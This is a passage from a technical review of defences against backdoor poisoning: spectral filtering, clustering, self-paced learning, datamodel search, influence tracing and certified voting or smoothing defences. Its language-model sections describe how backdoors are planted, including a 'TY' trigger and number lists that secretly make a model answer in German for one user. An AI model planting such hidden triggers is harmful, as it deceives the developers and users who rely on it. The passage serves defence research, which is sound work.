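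Hayase and colleagues counted the poisoned images that remained after filtering with different values of α. When 250 images carried one of two pixel triggers, 30 remained with α = 4, compared with 69 when all directions counted equally and 97 when only the top direction counted. With 500 images and a single trigger, the corresponding numbers were 0, 3 and 118.

### Results against the plain spectral method

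Hayase and colleagues compared the backdoor's success rate after filtering and retraining, again with truck images labelled "deer":

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Plain spectral | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three different pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
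| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

In the second row, the two older methods made the backdoor stronger, presumably because they deleted clean images and left most of the poison. Across all 15 attacks with pixel or periodic triggers, the success rate after SPECTRE was at most 0.4%. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine tests with clean-label poison, while the plain method did so in only two.

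SPECTRE also discards less clean data because it first identifies the class under attack. It computes the highest average score for each class and filters only the class with the greatest value. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, it identified the right class whenever the undefended backdoor worked more than a third of the time. A defender who expects 250 poisoned images would then remove 375 images in total, instead of 375 from each of ten classes. If SPECTRE picks the wrong class, all the poisoned images stay in the training data.

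### Why ordinary whitening can fail

Hayase and colleagues had shown by experiment that robust whitening works. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) gave the first theoretical justification. Its setting is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their data to the central server, but the analysis also applies to an ordinary training set.

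They prove a guarantee for the case where clean and poisoned representations each follow a bell curve and the poison is less spread out than the clean data in every direction. Let ρ be the distance between the two means after whitening with the clean covariance, and ξ the poison's greatest variance on the same scale. For any power m, if

ρ ≥ c √(log(1/ε) + ξ)

then filtering reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times εᵐ, with a probability of at least 90%. Here ε is measured against the whole set, and both constants depend only on m.

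As poison becomes rarer, this condition tightens much less than the one for the plain spectral method. When the poisoned share of a class falls from 5% to 0.01%, the gap required by Tran and colleagues' condition becomes 22 times as large, while the gap required by the new one less than doubles. This improvement depends on assuming a bell curve, whereas the older proof allowed any distribution with a finite variance. The new condition also needs a number of samples that grows with d²/ε³, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned share. For ten dimensions and 1% poison, d²/ε³ is already 100 million, so the theorem explains why the method can work but offers little assurance about a real class of 5,000 images.

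Wang and colleagues then construct a case that meets the separation condition but defeats the other methods. The clean data are narrow in one direction and wide in all the others, and the poison lies along the narrow direction, as in the two-dimensional example. Without whitening, widening the clean data turns the top direction arbitrarily far from the poison's. With ordinary whitening, every direction has the same variance, so the top direction is effectively random and, in a space with many dimensions, almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the poison's.

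This argument concerns scores based on the top direction alone. In the two-dimensional example, ordinary whitening still leaves the poison 3.8 units from the mean, farther than nearly all clean examples, and a score that uses every direction could detect that. This probably explains why ordinary whitening was sometimes useful in Hayase and colleagues' experiments, which used α = 4:

| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
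|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Three different pixels | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| One type of clean-label poison | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

### Failures on other data

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) points out that the separation between poisoned and clean examples in representation space can be weak when poison is rare, and that attackers can deliberately suppress it.

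In tests of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE caught between 78% and 100% of the poison. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, it caught more than 98% in four of nine attacks, 39% in another and none in the remaining four. It may have chosen the wrong class in those four, since GTSRB has 43 classes. With no poison present, it flagged 7.5% of CIFAR-10 and 3.1% of GTSRB.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports similarly uneven results. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a small number of synthetic images, and the attack plants the backdoor in those images. SPECTRE detected the poisoned images well on some distilled datasets but could not separate them on CIFAR-10, even when it examined only the target class. This may be partly because a distilled set has very few images from which to estimate a covariance.

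Wang and colleagues found that when a model is trained repeatedly, a filter that misses a little poison in each round eventually lets the backdoor in. With 15% of the devices malicious, a version of SPECTRE that compared the devices' average representations still let the backdoor succeed 99% of the time on handwritten characters and 76% of the time on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues reduced both rates to about 1% by training a second model with the filter, stopping its training early, and using its prediction whenever the main model predicted the target class.

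### Newer detectors and conflicting benchmarks

Later clustering methods drop some of the original assumptions. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) sets the number of clusters from the density of the points. It then tests whether adding the features of a cluster's centre to benign examples makes the network misclassify them, and does not use cluster size. This should avoid the failure Tamang found when poisoned examples made up half a class.

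Qi and colleagues instead change how the network is trained. Their method, confusion training, adds clean images with random wrong labels to the suspect data. The wrong labels prevent the network from learning ordinary features, but the trigger still predicts the attacker's label. Examples whose assigned labels the network still predicts are therefore suspect. With a small clean sample, the method caught at least 94% of the poisoned examples in every test on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with a false positive rate of at most 3.5%.

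*SCR*, published in November 2026, reports weaker results for confusion training. In its CIFAR-10 tests, confusion training caught none of the poison in two of ten attacks, one of them designed to suppress separation. SPECTRE caught between 54% and 100%. *SCR*'s own detector, which uses clean reference images, caught at least 98% in every attack.

SPECTRE nevertheless raised fewer false alarms. Against the *BadNets* attack with 500 poisoned images, it caught 474 with a false positive rate of 0.05%, so about 95% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The new detector caught 491 with a false positive rate of 1.02%, so only about half of the images it flagged were poisoned. If reviewing flagged images takes a lot of work, SPECTRE could be the better choice. A defender who deletes every flagged image without review would probably prefer the new detector, since this would remove only about 1%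 of the clean images.

Benchmarks can disagree even about an old method. *RPP* (2026) reports these detection rates for activation clustering, compared here with those of Qi and colleagues on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Qi and colleagues | *RPP* |
|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* (a fixed patch) | 100% | 98% |
| WaNet (a slight warping of the image) | 95% | 23% |
| Adap-Patch (designed to suppress separation) | 0% | 92% |
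| Adap-Blend (designed to suppress separation) | 0% | 88% |

Differences in the amount of poison, the network or the rule for judging clusters could each produce such a gap. Results can also vary widely between runs. Qi and colleagues report an average detection rate of 66% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46 points, against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the image. Two runs that caught about 98% of the poison and one that caught none would give these figures.

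Some researchers now use these detectors without deleting any data. In Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues' *SCRUB-FL* (2026), each device in a federated system runs spectral scoring and clustering on its own data, then trains a small generator to imitate the suspicious examples. The server combines the generators and uses them to train the finished model to stop associating such examples with any particular label. In tests with up to 40% of the devices malicious, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to as little as 3.88%. However, the method relies on malicious devices to run the detectors and train their generators honestly, and an attacker who knew about the defence would have a strong reason not to.

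## When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

The detectors described so far look for a difference between poisoned and clean examples. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defender cannot count on finding one, because without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor trigger from a rare natural feature.

### Hats and tennis balls

In one example, researchers generated images of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They left the label "cat" unchanged. Networks trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as "cat" when a hat appeared on them. The hat works as a trigger, but the pictures are fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so someone who photographed cats in hats could have innocently supplied much the same data.

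In the second example, nobody altered the training data. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary network classify it as "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues cite a similar finding for CIFAR-10, where antlers make a network more likely to predict "deer". *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes triggers that inputs can already contain, such as a rare colour of car or a certain combination of words, so an attacker may not need to edit the input.

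A detector that receives only the training set has no record of how the data was produced. If an attacker and an innocent photographer could have produced the same set, the detector must give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the set, which records of who supplied each picture might provide.

A network that labels anything in a hat as a cat has a fault, whoever caused it, and a defender might reasonably delete the hat pictures. Deleting the tennis-ball pictures, however, would leave the network with no way to learn what a tennis ball looks like. If a backdoor is a behaviour that somebody planted, the network's response to tennis balls isn't one, although an attacker can exploit it in the same way.

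### What the argument rules out

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples, while Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a version of it in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their model, the attacker replaces a share of the training examples with samples from a second distribution, which must differ from the clean distribution by at least a set amount. The detector has to decide whether this has happened, using the training set and complete knowledge of the clean distribution. Assuming such complete knowledge favors the detector.

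If there are infinitely many possible examples, for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. The number of possible images is finite, but for the CIFAR-10 format it has about 7,400 digits. The training set that a universal detector would need grows roughly with the square root of that number, so the number of training examples would have about 3,700 digits. A method that reliably picked out the poisoned examples would also reveal whether there were any, so the result also rules out a universal method for picking them out.

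The theorem shows that every detector can be defeated by some attack, but not that a single attack defeats every detector. It does not cover poisoned examples that could never occur in clean data, which a defender who knew the clean distribution could recognise. Pichler and colleagues state that detection can still work in specific scenarios. They also complain that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they raise false alarms on clean ones.

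A detector can therefore be sound where its assumptions hold. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind four families of defence, which appear here along with the distance filters and their own method:

| Defence | What it assumes | What breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere and slab filters | Harmful points lie far from their class mean | Data with so many features that harmful points fit among the clean ones |
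| Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | Poisoned and clean examples have different representations | Attacks designed to suppress the difference |
| Methods that look for a particular kind of trigger | The trigger is small or has some other known form | A large trigger that looks natural, such as a hat |
| Self-paced learning | Training on poison does not improve accuracy on clean examples | Clean-label poison that also teaches the network something true |
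| Certificates from many models | Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | Classes that can be learned only from a few rare examples |
| Search for the strongest feature | No other feature with as many examples affects the network as much | A weak backdoor, or so much poison that one more example changes nothing |

### Self-paced learning

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) assumes that clean and poisoned examples are incompatible, meaning that training on one kind does not make a network more accurate on the other. For example, training on an image of an aeroplane with a trigger and the label "bird" does not help a network recognise real birds, and training on real birds does not help it label that aeroplane "bird".

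To test whether a group of examples belongs together, the defender can train on a random part of the group and measure the error on all of it. Adding incompatible examples never reduces this error. Jin and colleagues prove that if the two kinds are incompatible throughout, the smallest group with the lowest possible error contains only one kind. Nobody could check every possible group, so they approximate the search with an algorithm called inverse self-paced learning:

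1. Train a network on a random part of the current group, which at first is the whole training set.
2. Compute the network's loss on every example in the set, and average it with the losses from earlier rounds.
3. Keep the examples with the lowest losses as the new group.
4. Repeat these steps, keeping a smaller share each time, until the group reaches a chosen size.
5. Set the group aside and start again with the remaining examples.

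Poison that the network has learned to fit can survive the loss filter that Koh and colleagues tested, and it can also survive these steps by forming a group of its own. To remove it, the defender trains one network on each group and applies each network to all the groups. A group gets a vote from every network that labels more than half of it correctly. Votes from networks trained on larger groups count for more. The defender treats a group as clean if it gets more than half of the total vote. The method needs no trusted sample, but most of the data must be clean.

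Jin and colleagues tested the method in 165 scenarios on CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset. Poison usually made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the class the attacker drew on. The attack success rate fell below 1% in 134 scenarios, including 50 of 55 at the lowest level of poison and 36 of 55 at the highest. The main weakness was a larger trigger, an 8-by-8-pixel watermark, which the method stopped in only 12 of 24 scenarios on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by about two percentage points.

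Their own measurements suggest that the assumption might fail within the poisoned class. Clean-label poison lowered accuracy on clean images overall, as incompatibility requires, but raised it on clean images from that class. A network can learn about dogs from a correctly labelled picture of a dog, even if the picture has a trigger in the corner.

### The backdoor as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears or a red square. The support of a feature is the set of training examples that have it, so the trigger's support includes every example the attacker added it to.

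The strength of a feature is the amount a network learns from one more example of it. To measure this, they use the margin, which is the network's score for an example's label minus its highest score for any other label. On a poisoned example the label is the attacker's, so a rising margin means that the backdoor is getting stronger. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples with the feature when exactly k examples in the training set have it, not counting the one being tested. The strength at k is

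s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Adding one picture of a rare dog breed to the training data helps a network a good deal with that breed, but adding one picture containing grass makes little difference. To see how a trigger behaves, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the set. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in the half, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

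They argue that a successful attack implies the assumption. With no poisoned examples, the network rarely gives triggered images the attacker's label, so g is low. With all of them, g is high, so at some point in between, adding one more poisoned example must raise g a lot. However, the argument does not show at which value of k this happens, and the method measures strength at only one value.

Some natural features may be stronger than the backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to look for the planted one first. This is reasonable for a feature such as a hat. But if the feature is a tennis ball, a defender who deletes the examples that support it loses the class it identifies and keeps the backdoor.

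### Datamodels and a four-image example

Measuring a feature's strength directly requires knowing which examples have the feature, which is what the defender wants to find out. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this problem by using datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. A datamodel for one image assigns a weight to every training example. The sum of the weights in a subset estimates the margin that a network trained on that subset would have on the image. The researchers find the weights by training many networks on random subsets and fitting a linear regression to the results. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a datamodel for each of them gives 2.5 billion weights in total.

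The defender can use the table to estimate the strength of any feature without further training. For each example that supports the feature, the defender takes the average weight that the supporting examples have on it and subtracts the average weight that the non-supporting examples have on it. The feature's estimated strength is the mean of these differences. The subtraction is necessary because the random subsets are all the same size, so including one more supporting example means including one fewer non-supporting example.

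Suppose a training set has four images, all labelled "dog". A and B are real dogs, while C and D are horses with a red square. The weights below are invented, and each image has no effect on itself:

| Image added to the training set | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

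C and D are one possible group. Their average effect on C is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and the average effect of A and B on C is 0, so the difference is 2. The difference for D is also 2, so the group has a strength of 2.

For A and B, the average effect of the group on each member is 2.5, but C and D also have an average effect of 1, so the strength is 1.5. For A and C, a mixed pair, the differences are 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 and 0 − 2 = −2, so the strength is −2.25. The other three mixed pairs have the same strength. The poisoned pair has the highest strength, even though the largest weights in the table are between the two real dogs.

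With four images there are only six pairs to check. For 50,000 images, finding the best group is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group is exactly the poisoned set if the backdoor is stronger than every other feature of the same size by enough to outweigh the datamodels' errors. The proof also assumes the defender knows how many examples are poisoned.

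In practice, they start from a random group and repeatedly swap one member for one outsider, choosing the swap that increases the total most, until no swap increases it. In the four-image example, a search that starts from A and C would replace A with D and find the poisoned pair. But a search that starts from A and B would stop immediately, because any one swap leads to a mixed pair. The researchers therefore run 1,000 searches from random starting points for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. They score each image by how often it appears in the final groups, giving less weight to appearances in large groups, and remove the images with the highest scores.

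### Eight experiments on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this method against eight attacks, training 100,000 networks for each. Some attacks used a fixed mark in the corner of the image. Others used a three-part trigger, with one part in each poisoned training image and all three in the test images. In two of the four clean-label attacks, the attacker distorted the pictures before adding the trigger, to make the network rely on it.

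The table gives percentage accuracy on test images with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 87% without a defence, so a figure near that level means the trigger no longer works.

| Attack and poison fraction | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 31 | 86 | 85 |
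| 2. Dirty-label, 5% | 13 | 13 | – | 14 | 86 | 83 |
| 3. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 50 | 49 | 45 | 78 | 86 | 84 |
| 4. Dirty-label, 5% | 11 | 11 | – | 13 | 85 | 84 |
| 5. Clean-label, distorted, 1.5% | 76 | 83 | 81 | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| 6. Clean-label, distorted, 5% | 42 | 51 | 51 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| 7. Clean-label, undistorted, 5% | 72 | 73 | 77 | 83 | 82 | 84 |
| 8. Clean-label, undistorted, 10% | 52 | 57 | 52 | 72 | 71 | 85 |

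These poison fractions are nominally shares of the whole training set. In experiment 8 that would mean poisoning every image in the target class, so the clean-label figures may be shares of the class instead.

The strongest-feature method reduced the attack success rate to between 0.8% and 3.6% in all eight experiments, but self-paced learning did slightly better in the first six. Self-paced learning also kept 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points more accuracy on ordinary images every time. The strongest-feature method removes 10% of the training set, or 20% in experiment 2, and this lowered its accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points compared with no defence.

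The advantage of searching for the strongest feature comes from the last two experiments, especially the eighth, where the attack still succeeded 3% of the time after that search and 26% after self-paced learning. Incompatibility should fail when the poisoned pictures are undistorted and correctly labelled, as they are here. A defender who expects mislabelled poison would do better with self-paced learning.

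SPECTRE left the attack success rate in experiment 1 at 88%, although Hayase and colleagues had reported rates below 1% after using it against similar triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues used the published SPECTRE code and do not explain the difference.

They also checked the assumption separately from the search, using the true list of poisoned images to estimate how strongly the backdoor affected each training image. In seven of the experiments, this estimate ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one at least 97% of the time. The search, which doesn't use that list, did so only 74% of the time in experiment 3 and 80% in experiment 4. The assumption held in those two experiments, but the approximate search lost much of the information. The attacks still failed after retraining, so the search must have removed enough of the poisoned images.

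Experiment 2 was the exception, at only 61%. With 5% of the whole set poisoned, a random half of CIFAR-10 contains about 1,250 poisoned images. The networks had already learned the backdoor fully from that many, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random subsets of 30% instead, the figure rose to 99%. This shows the gap in the argument for the assumption, because the strength was large at some number of poisoned images but not at the number first measured. They diagnosed the problem by plotting the margins of images they knew to be poisoned. A defender would not know which images those were, and would have to try several subset sizes, training many thousands of networks for each.

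### The cost, and cheaper estimates of influence

Each network took about 40 seconds to train, and 16 graphics processors trained 100,000 of them in roughly a day. This is practical for a small network and small pictures. If each training run occupied one processor for a day, 100,000 runs would take 274 processor-years.

Influence functions are an alternative that takes less computation because they estimate the effect of a training example from a single trained network. The gradient of a loss is a list of how quickly the loss changes with each of the network's weights. If the gradients for a training example and a test example point in similar directions, training on the first should reduce the loss on the second. The classical formula also corrects for the curvature of the total training loss. Computing this correction exactly is slow for a large network, so most methods approximate it.

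On their own, these estimates have been disappointing at finding poison. In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) start from one test image that the backdoored network gets wrong and look for the training images responsible. In a *BadNets* attack that poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 training images (1% of the set), a standard approximation called EK-FAC found 67% of the poisoned images, but fewer than 3% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

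They improve on this by changing the test image and checking which training images lose their influence on it. They give it a random label, blur or rotate it, and recompute the influence of every training image. The influence of poisoned images falls sharply under nearly every change, while clean images show no consistent pattern. The method flags images whose influence falls far enough almost every time. In the same *BadNets* attack, it found 99% of the poisoned images, and 18% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Removing every flagged image therefore still deletes about 2,300 clean ones. After retraining, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset in the main tests, while the next best methods reached this level in three.

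One of those attacks, Witches' Brew, uses clean-label poison to target a single test image. On CIFAR-10, the method found only 19% of the poison, yet removing the flagged images stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead removed only the other 81%, the attack still succeeded every time. A low detection rate can be enough if the detector finds the examples that the attack depends on.

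*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also found influence methods weak at tracing backdoors. The poison again made up 1% of the training set, and a score called InfoLoss retrieved the responsible images almost perfectly.

### Tracing backdoors in language models

Gradients are harder to use with language models, because the models have billions of weights and the size of a gradient depends heavily on the length of the text. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instructions. They poisoned 5% of the set by adding the trigger "TY" to the instruction and changing the sentiment of the answer. Seven existing methods then ranked the training examples by their influence on a bad answer from the finished model. Only 4–8% of their top 250 examples were poisoned, close to the 5% that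 random selection would give.

Their own method, RepT, works with representations instead of weights. It describes each example by the model's representation at the end of the prompt and the change to that representation that would make the answer's first word more likely. It then ranks the training examples by how closely their descriptions match that of the bad answer. On all three models, at least 99.7% of the 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned. In a related test on a 7-billion-parameter model, RepT took 22 minutes, while classical influence functions took 20 hours.

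A shared trigger may make this kind of match unusually easy. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, in which a trigger led to a wrong answer only in certain contexts. Other training examples contained the same trigger in different contexts, with correct answers. Ranking by representation similarity alone flagged 21% of these harmless examples, twice as many as random selection did.

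The best results came from TracIn, a method that adds up the similarity between gradients at several stages of training. On a summary measure of precision where random ranking scored 0.11, TracIn scored 0.48 when it used the loss on the whole response and 0.87 when it used only the model's score for the attacker's chosen answer. Removing the top 10% of examples in the higher-scoring ranking cut the attack success rate from 81% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

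*Daunce* (2025) tested backdoors in GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, commercial models whose weights are secret. It reports that for queries that triggered a backdoor, the training examples it ranked as most influential consistently included poisoned ones. This evidence comes from a random sample of queries and is not a measured detection rate.

These language-model methods explain a bad output that somebody has already seen, so they suit an investigation better than a first screening. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) doesn't need such an output to find poison in the training data of models that summarise text. It measures each training example's influence on 1,000 clean documents and passes the top 20% to a second filter that examines their meaning. The first stage takes less than an hour on one processor for a model with 400 million parameters. This stage assumes that poison has an unusually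 large effect on clean documents. That may be true of an attack that biases every summary, but it is doubtful for a backdoor, since in Khaddaj and colleagues' red-square test the amount of poison had no visible effect on clean images.

Scoring examples one at a time may also miss poison that works only when mixed with clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

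Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. If every example mentions Michael, the model can learn the tendency towards German as part of continuing any list, and the name has no special role. When other users' lists show the same task without that tendency, only the name can explain the difference.

A datamodel assigns each example a fixed weight whatever else is in the training set, so it cannot represent this dependence. It might still give the poisoned lists high weights, because random subsets of the mixture would contain both kinds of list in similar proportions. But a defender who fine-tuned a model on a suspicious batch alone would see no German. An influence method might also flag the clean lists, since the backdoor does not form without them.

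## Guarantees from training many models instead of filtering

A defender who cannot reliably recognise poisoned examples can instead train many models on different parts of the data and take the majority vote of their predictions. If each poisoned example can affect only a few of the models, a large enough majority is guaranteed to hold, whatever the poisoned examples look like. This method leaves the poisoned examples in the training set and does not identify them.

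### One vote per partition

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts. It assigns each example to a part using a number computed from that example, such as the sum of its pixel values. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds one example cannot move the others to different parts. The method trains a separate network on each part and predicts the label that gets the most votes from the networks.

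Adding or deleting one example alters one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the winner stays ahead after r changes as long as

n₁ − r > n₂ + r, or r < (n₁ − n₂)/2.

Suppose 50 models vote 33 to 17. Adding or deleting one training example can flip at most one vote, so the winner still leads by at least 26 to 24 after seven such changes, but an eighth can produce a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of whichever class comes first in a fixed list, so the prediction is guaranteed to survive eight changes if the winner comes first and seven if it doesn't. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different part of the training data. A guarantee against seven changes therefore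 covers only three altered examples.

The proof requires that training on the same part of the data always produce the same network, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed before training. The proof assumes nothing about what the data look like and requires no clean data. Suppose models trained on a suspect dataset vote 33 to 17. If the attacker made at most seven changes, undoing them would switch at most seven votes, so the clean dataset would have given the same answer.

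The drawback is that each network learns from a small share of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of additions and deletions at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
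| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

With k models, no prediction can be guaranteed to withstand more than about k/2 changes, so training more models raises that limit. But it also makes each model less accurate, and on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB this second effect is larger. The networks that Tran and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 were right 92–93% of the time, compared with 70% for voting, although some of that gap may come from the different network design. Accuracy falls most for rare classes, because voting works well only if features shared by many examples are enough to identify a class. If the training data included twenty pictures of an unusual dog breed, at most 20 of 1,200 models would train on any of them, and the rest would outvote those models.

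Training the 50 CIFAR-10 networks took only about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, because each was trained on a fiftieth of the images. The extra computation continues after training, since every prediction has to run through all 50 networks.

### Getting more out of the votes

A simple vote ignores models that voted for neither of the top two classes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of those two it scored higher.

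Suppose 20 of 50 models label a picture "cat", 12 label it "dog", and three other animals get 6 votes each. In a simple vote, an attacker can tie cat and dog at 16 by changing four votes. Now suppose the top two classes go to a run-off, where cat would beat any other class by 35 to 15. The attacker would have to change ten votes to tie the run-off, but only eight to knock cat out in the first round by bringing two other classes level with it. The prediction therefore survives seven changed votes instead of three.

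Rezaei and colleagues compared run-off voting with the method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which trains more models on overlapping subsets. Each example is still used to train the same share of the models, but an attacker gets the full effect of adding or deleting one only if all of those models would otherwise have voted for the winner. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that are correctly classified and certified against the stated number of additions and deletions.

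| Dataset | Changes | Overlapping subsets | Run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| MNIST | 500 | 32.0% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 61.3% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50.3% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 19.9% | 47.6% |
| GTSRB | 5 | 83.5% | 83.7% |
| GTSRB | 20 | 49.7% | 58.4% |

In this version of the run-off, each voter is a group of networks trained on the same part, so the CIFAR-10 figures required 1,600 networks and the MNIST figures 19,200. The run-off also works with one network per part. For 250 parts of CIFAR-10, training then took about 3 hours, compared with 47 hours for overlapping subsets, and the run-off still did better when the number of changes was large.

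The numbers of poisoned images certified for CIFAR-10 are small compared with those in real attacks, such as Hayase and colleagues' backdoor, which used 125. An attack that exceeds the certified number may still fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Random subsamples

Bagging, an older technique for combining models, trains each model on k examples drawn at random from the n training examples, with repeats allowed. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved that bagging provides its own certificate of robustness to poisoning.

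If an attacker alters r examples, a subsample misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)ᵏ. Models trained on those subsamples are the same as they would have been without the attack. The attacker can therefore take at most a share 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ of the votes from the winner and give the same share to the runner-up. If p₁ and p₂ are their shares before the attack, the prediction stands when

p₁ − p₂ > 2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ].

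For 100 altered examples among MNIST's 60,000, and subsamples of 100, the right-hand side is about 0.31, so a vote of 66% to 34% is just enough. Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of the test images with those settings. An altered image counts once here, not twice. They also proved that certifying more requires assumptions about how the models learn.

The shares p₁ and p₂ refer to all possible subsamples, but Jia and colleagues estimated them from 1,000 trained models, so their certificates hold with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. As with partitions, larger subsamples make the models more accurate but are more likely to contain poisoned examples.

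### Adding noise to labels or inputs

Randomized smoothing began as a defence for test inputs. The defender adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction, which a small change to the input then cannot easily overturn. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, apply the noise to the training labels instead. With two classes, they flip each label with probability q and ask how often the resulting classifier would give the same answer. If it does so with probability p, the prediction survives r flipped labels whenever

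r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))].

With q = 0.4 and p = 0.99, the prediction survives 19 flips. With q = 0.1 and the same p, it survives none. More noise makes a given majority worth more, but it also makes large majorities harder to get, and on harder datasets less noise worked better. (A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many flips.)

Taken literally, the method would require training thousands of classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using a linear classifier on fixed features, fitted by least squares. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound p with a formula. The certificate then holds with certainty and takes little more computation than ordinary classification. On the Dogfish photographs, they could reverse an undefended classifier's answer on more than 99% of the test images by flipping at most 23 of the 1,800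 labels. The smoothed classifier provably got 81.3% right under the same attack.

Levine and Feizi certified predictions against more label flips by having many models vote. If the attacker can change only labels, the images can be trusted, so every model can learn features from all the images and needs only the labels from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, predictions for half the test images were certified against 392 flips, compared with 175 for label smoothing, and accuracy without an attack was 89%.

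Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add noise to the training inputs to defend against triggers. They make up to 1,000 copies of the training set, add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every image, and train a model on each copy. Suppose r training images carry the same trigger, of size ‖δ‖. A test image with the trigger gets the same answer as it would if the triggers had never been in the training images, provided that

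‖δ‖ × √r < (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

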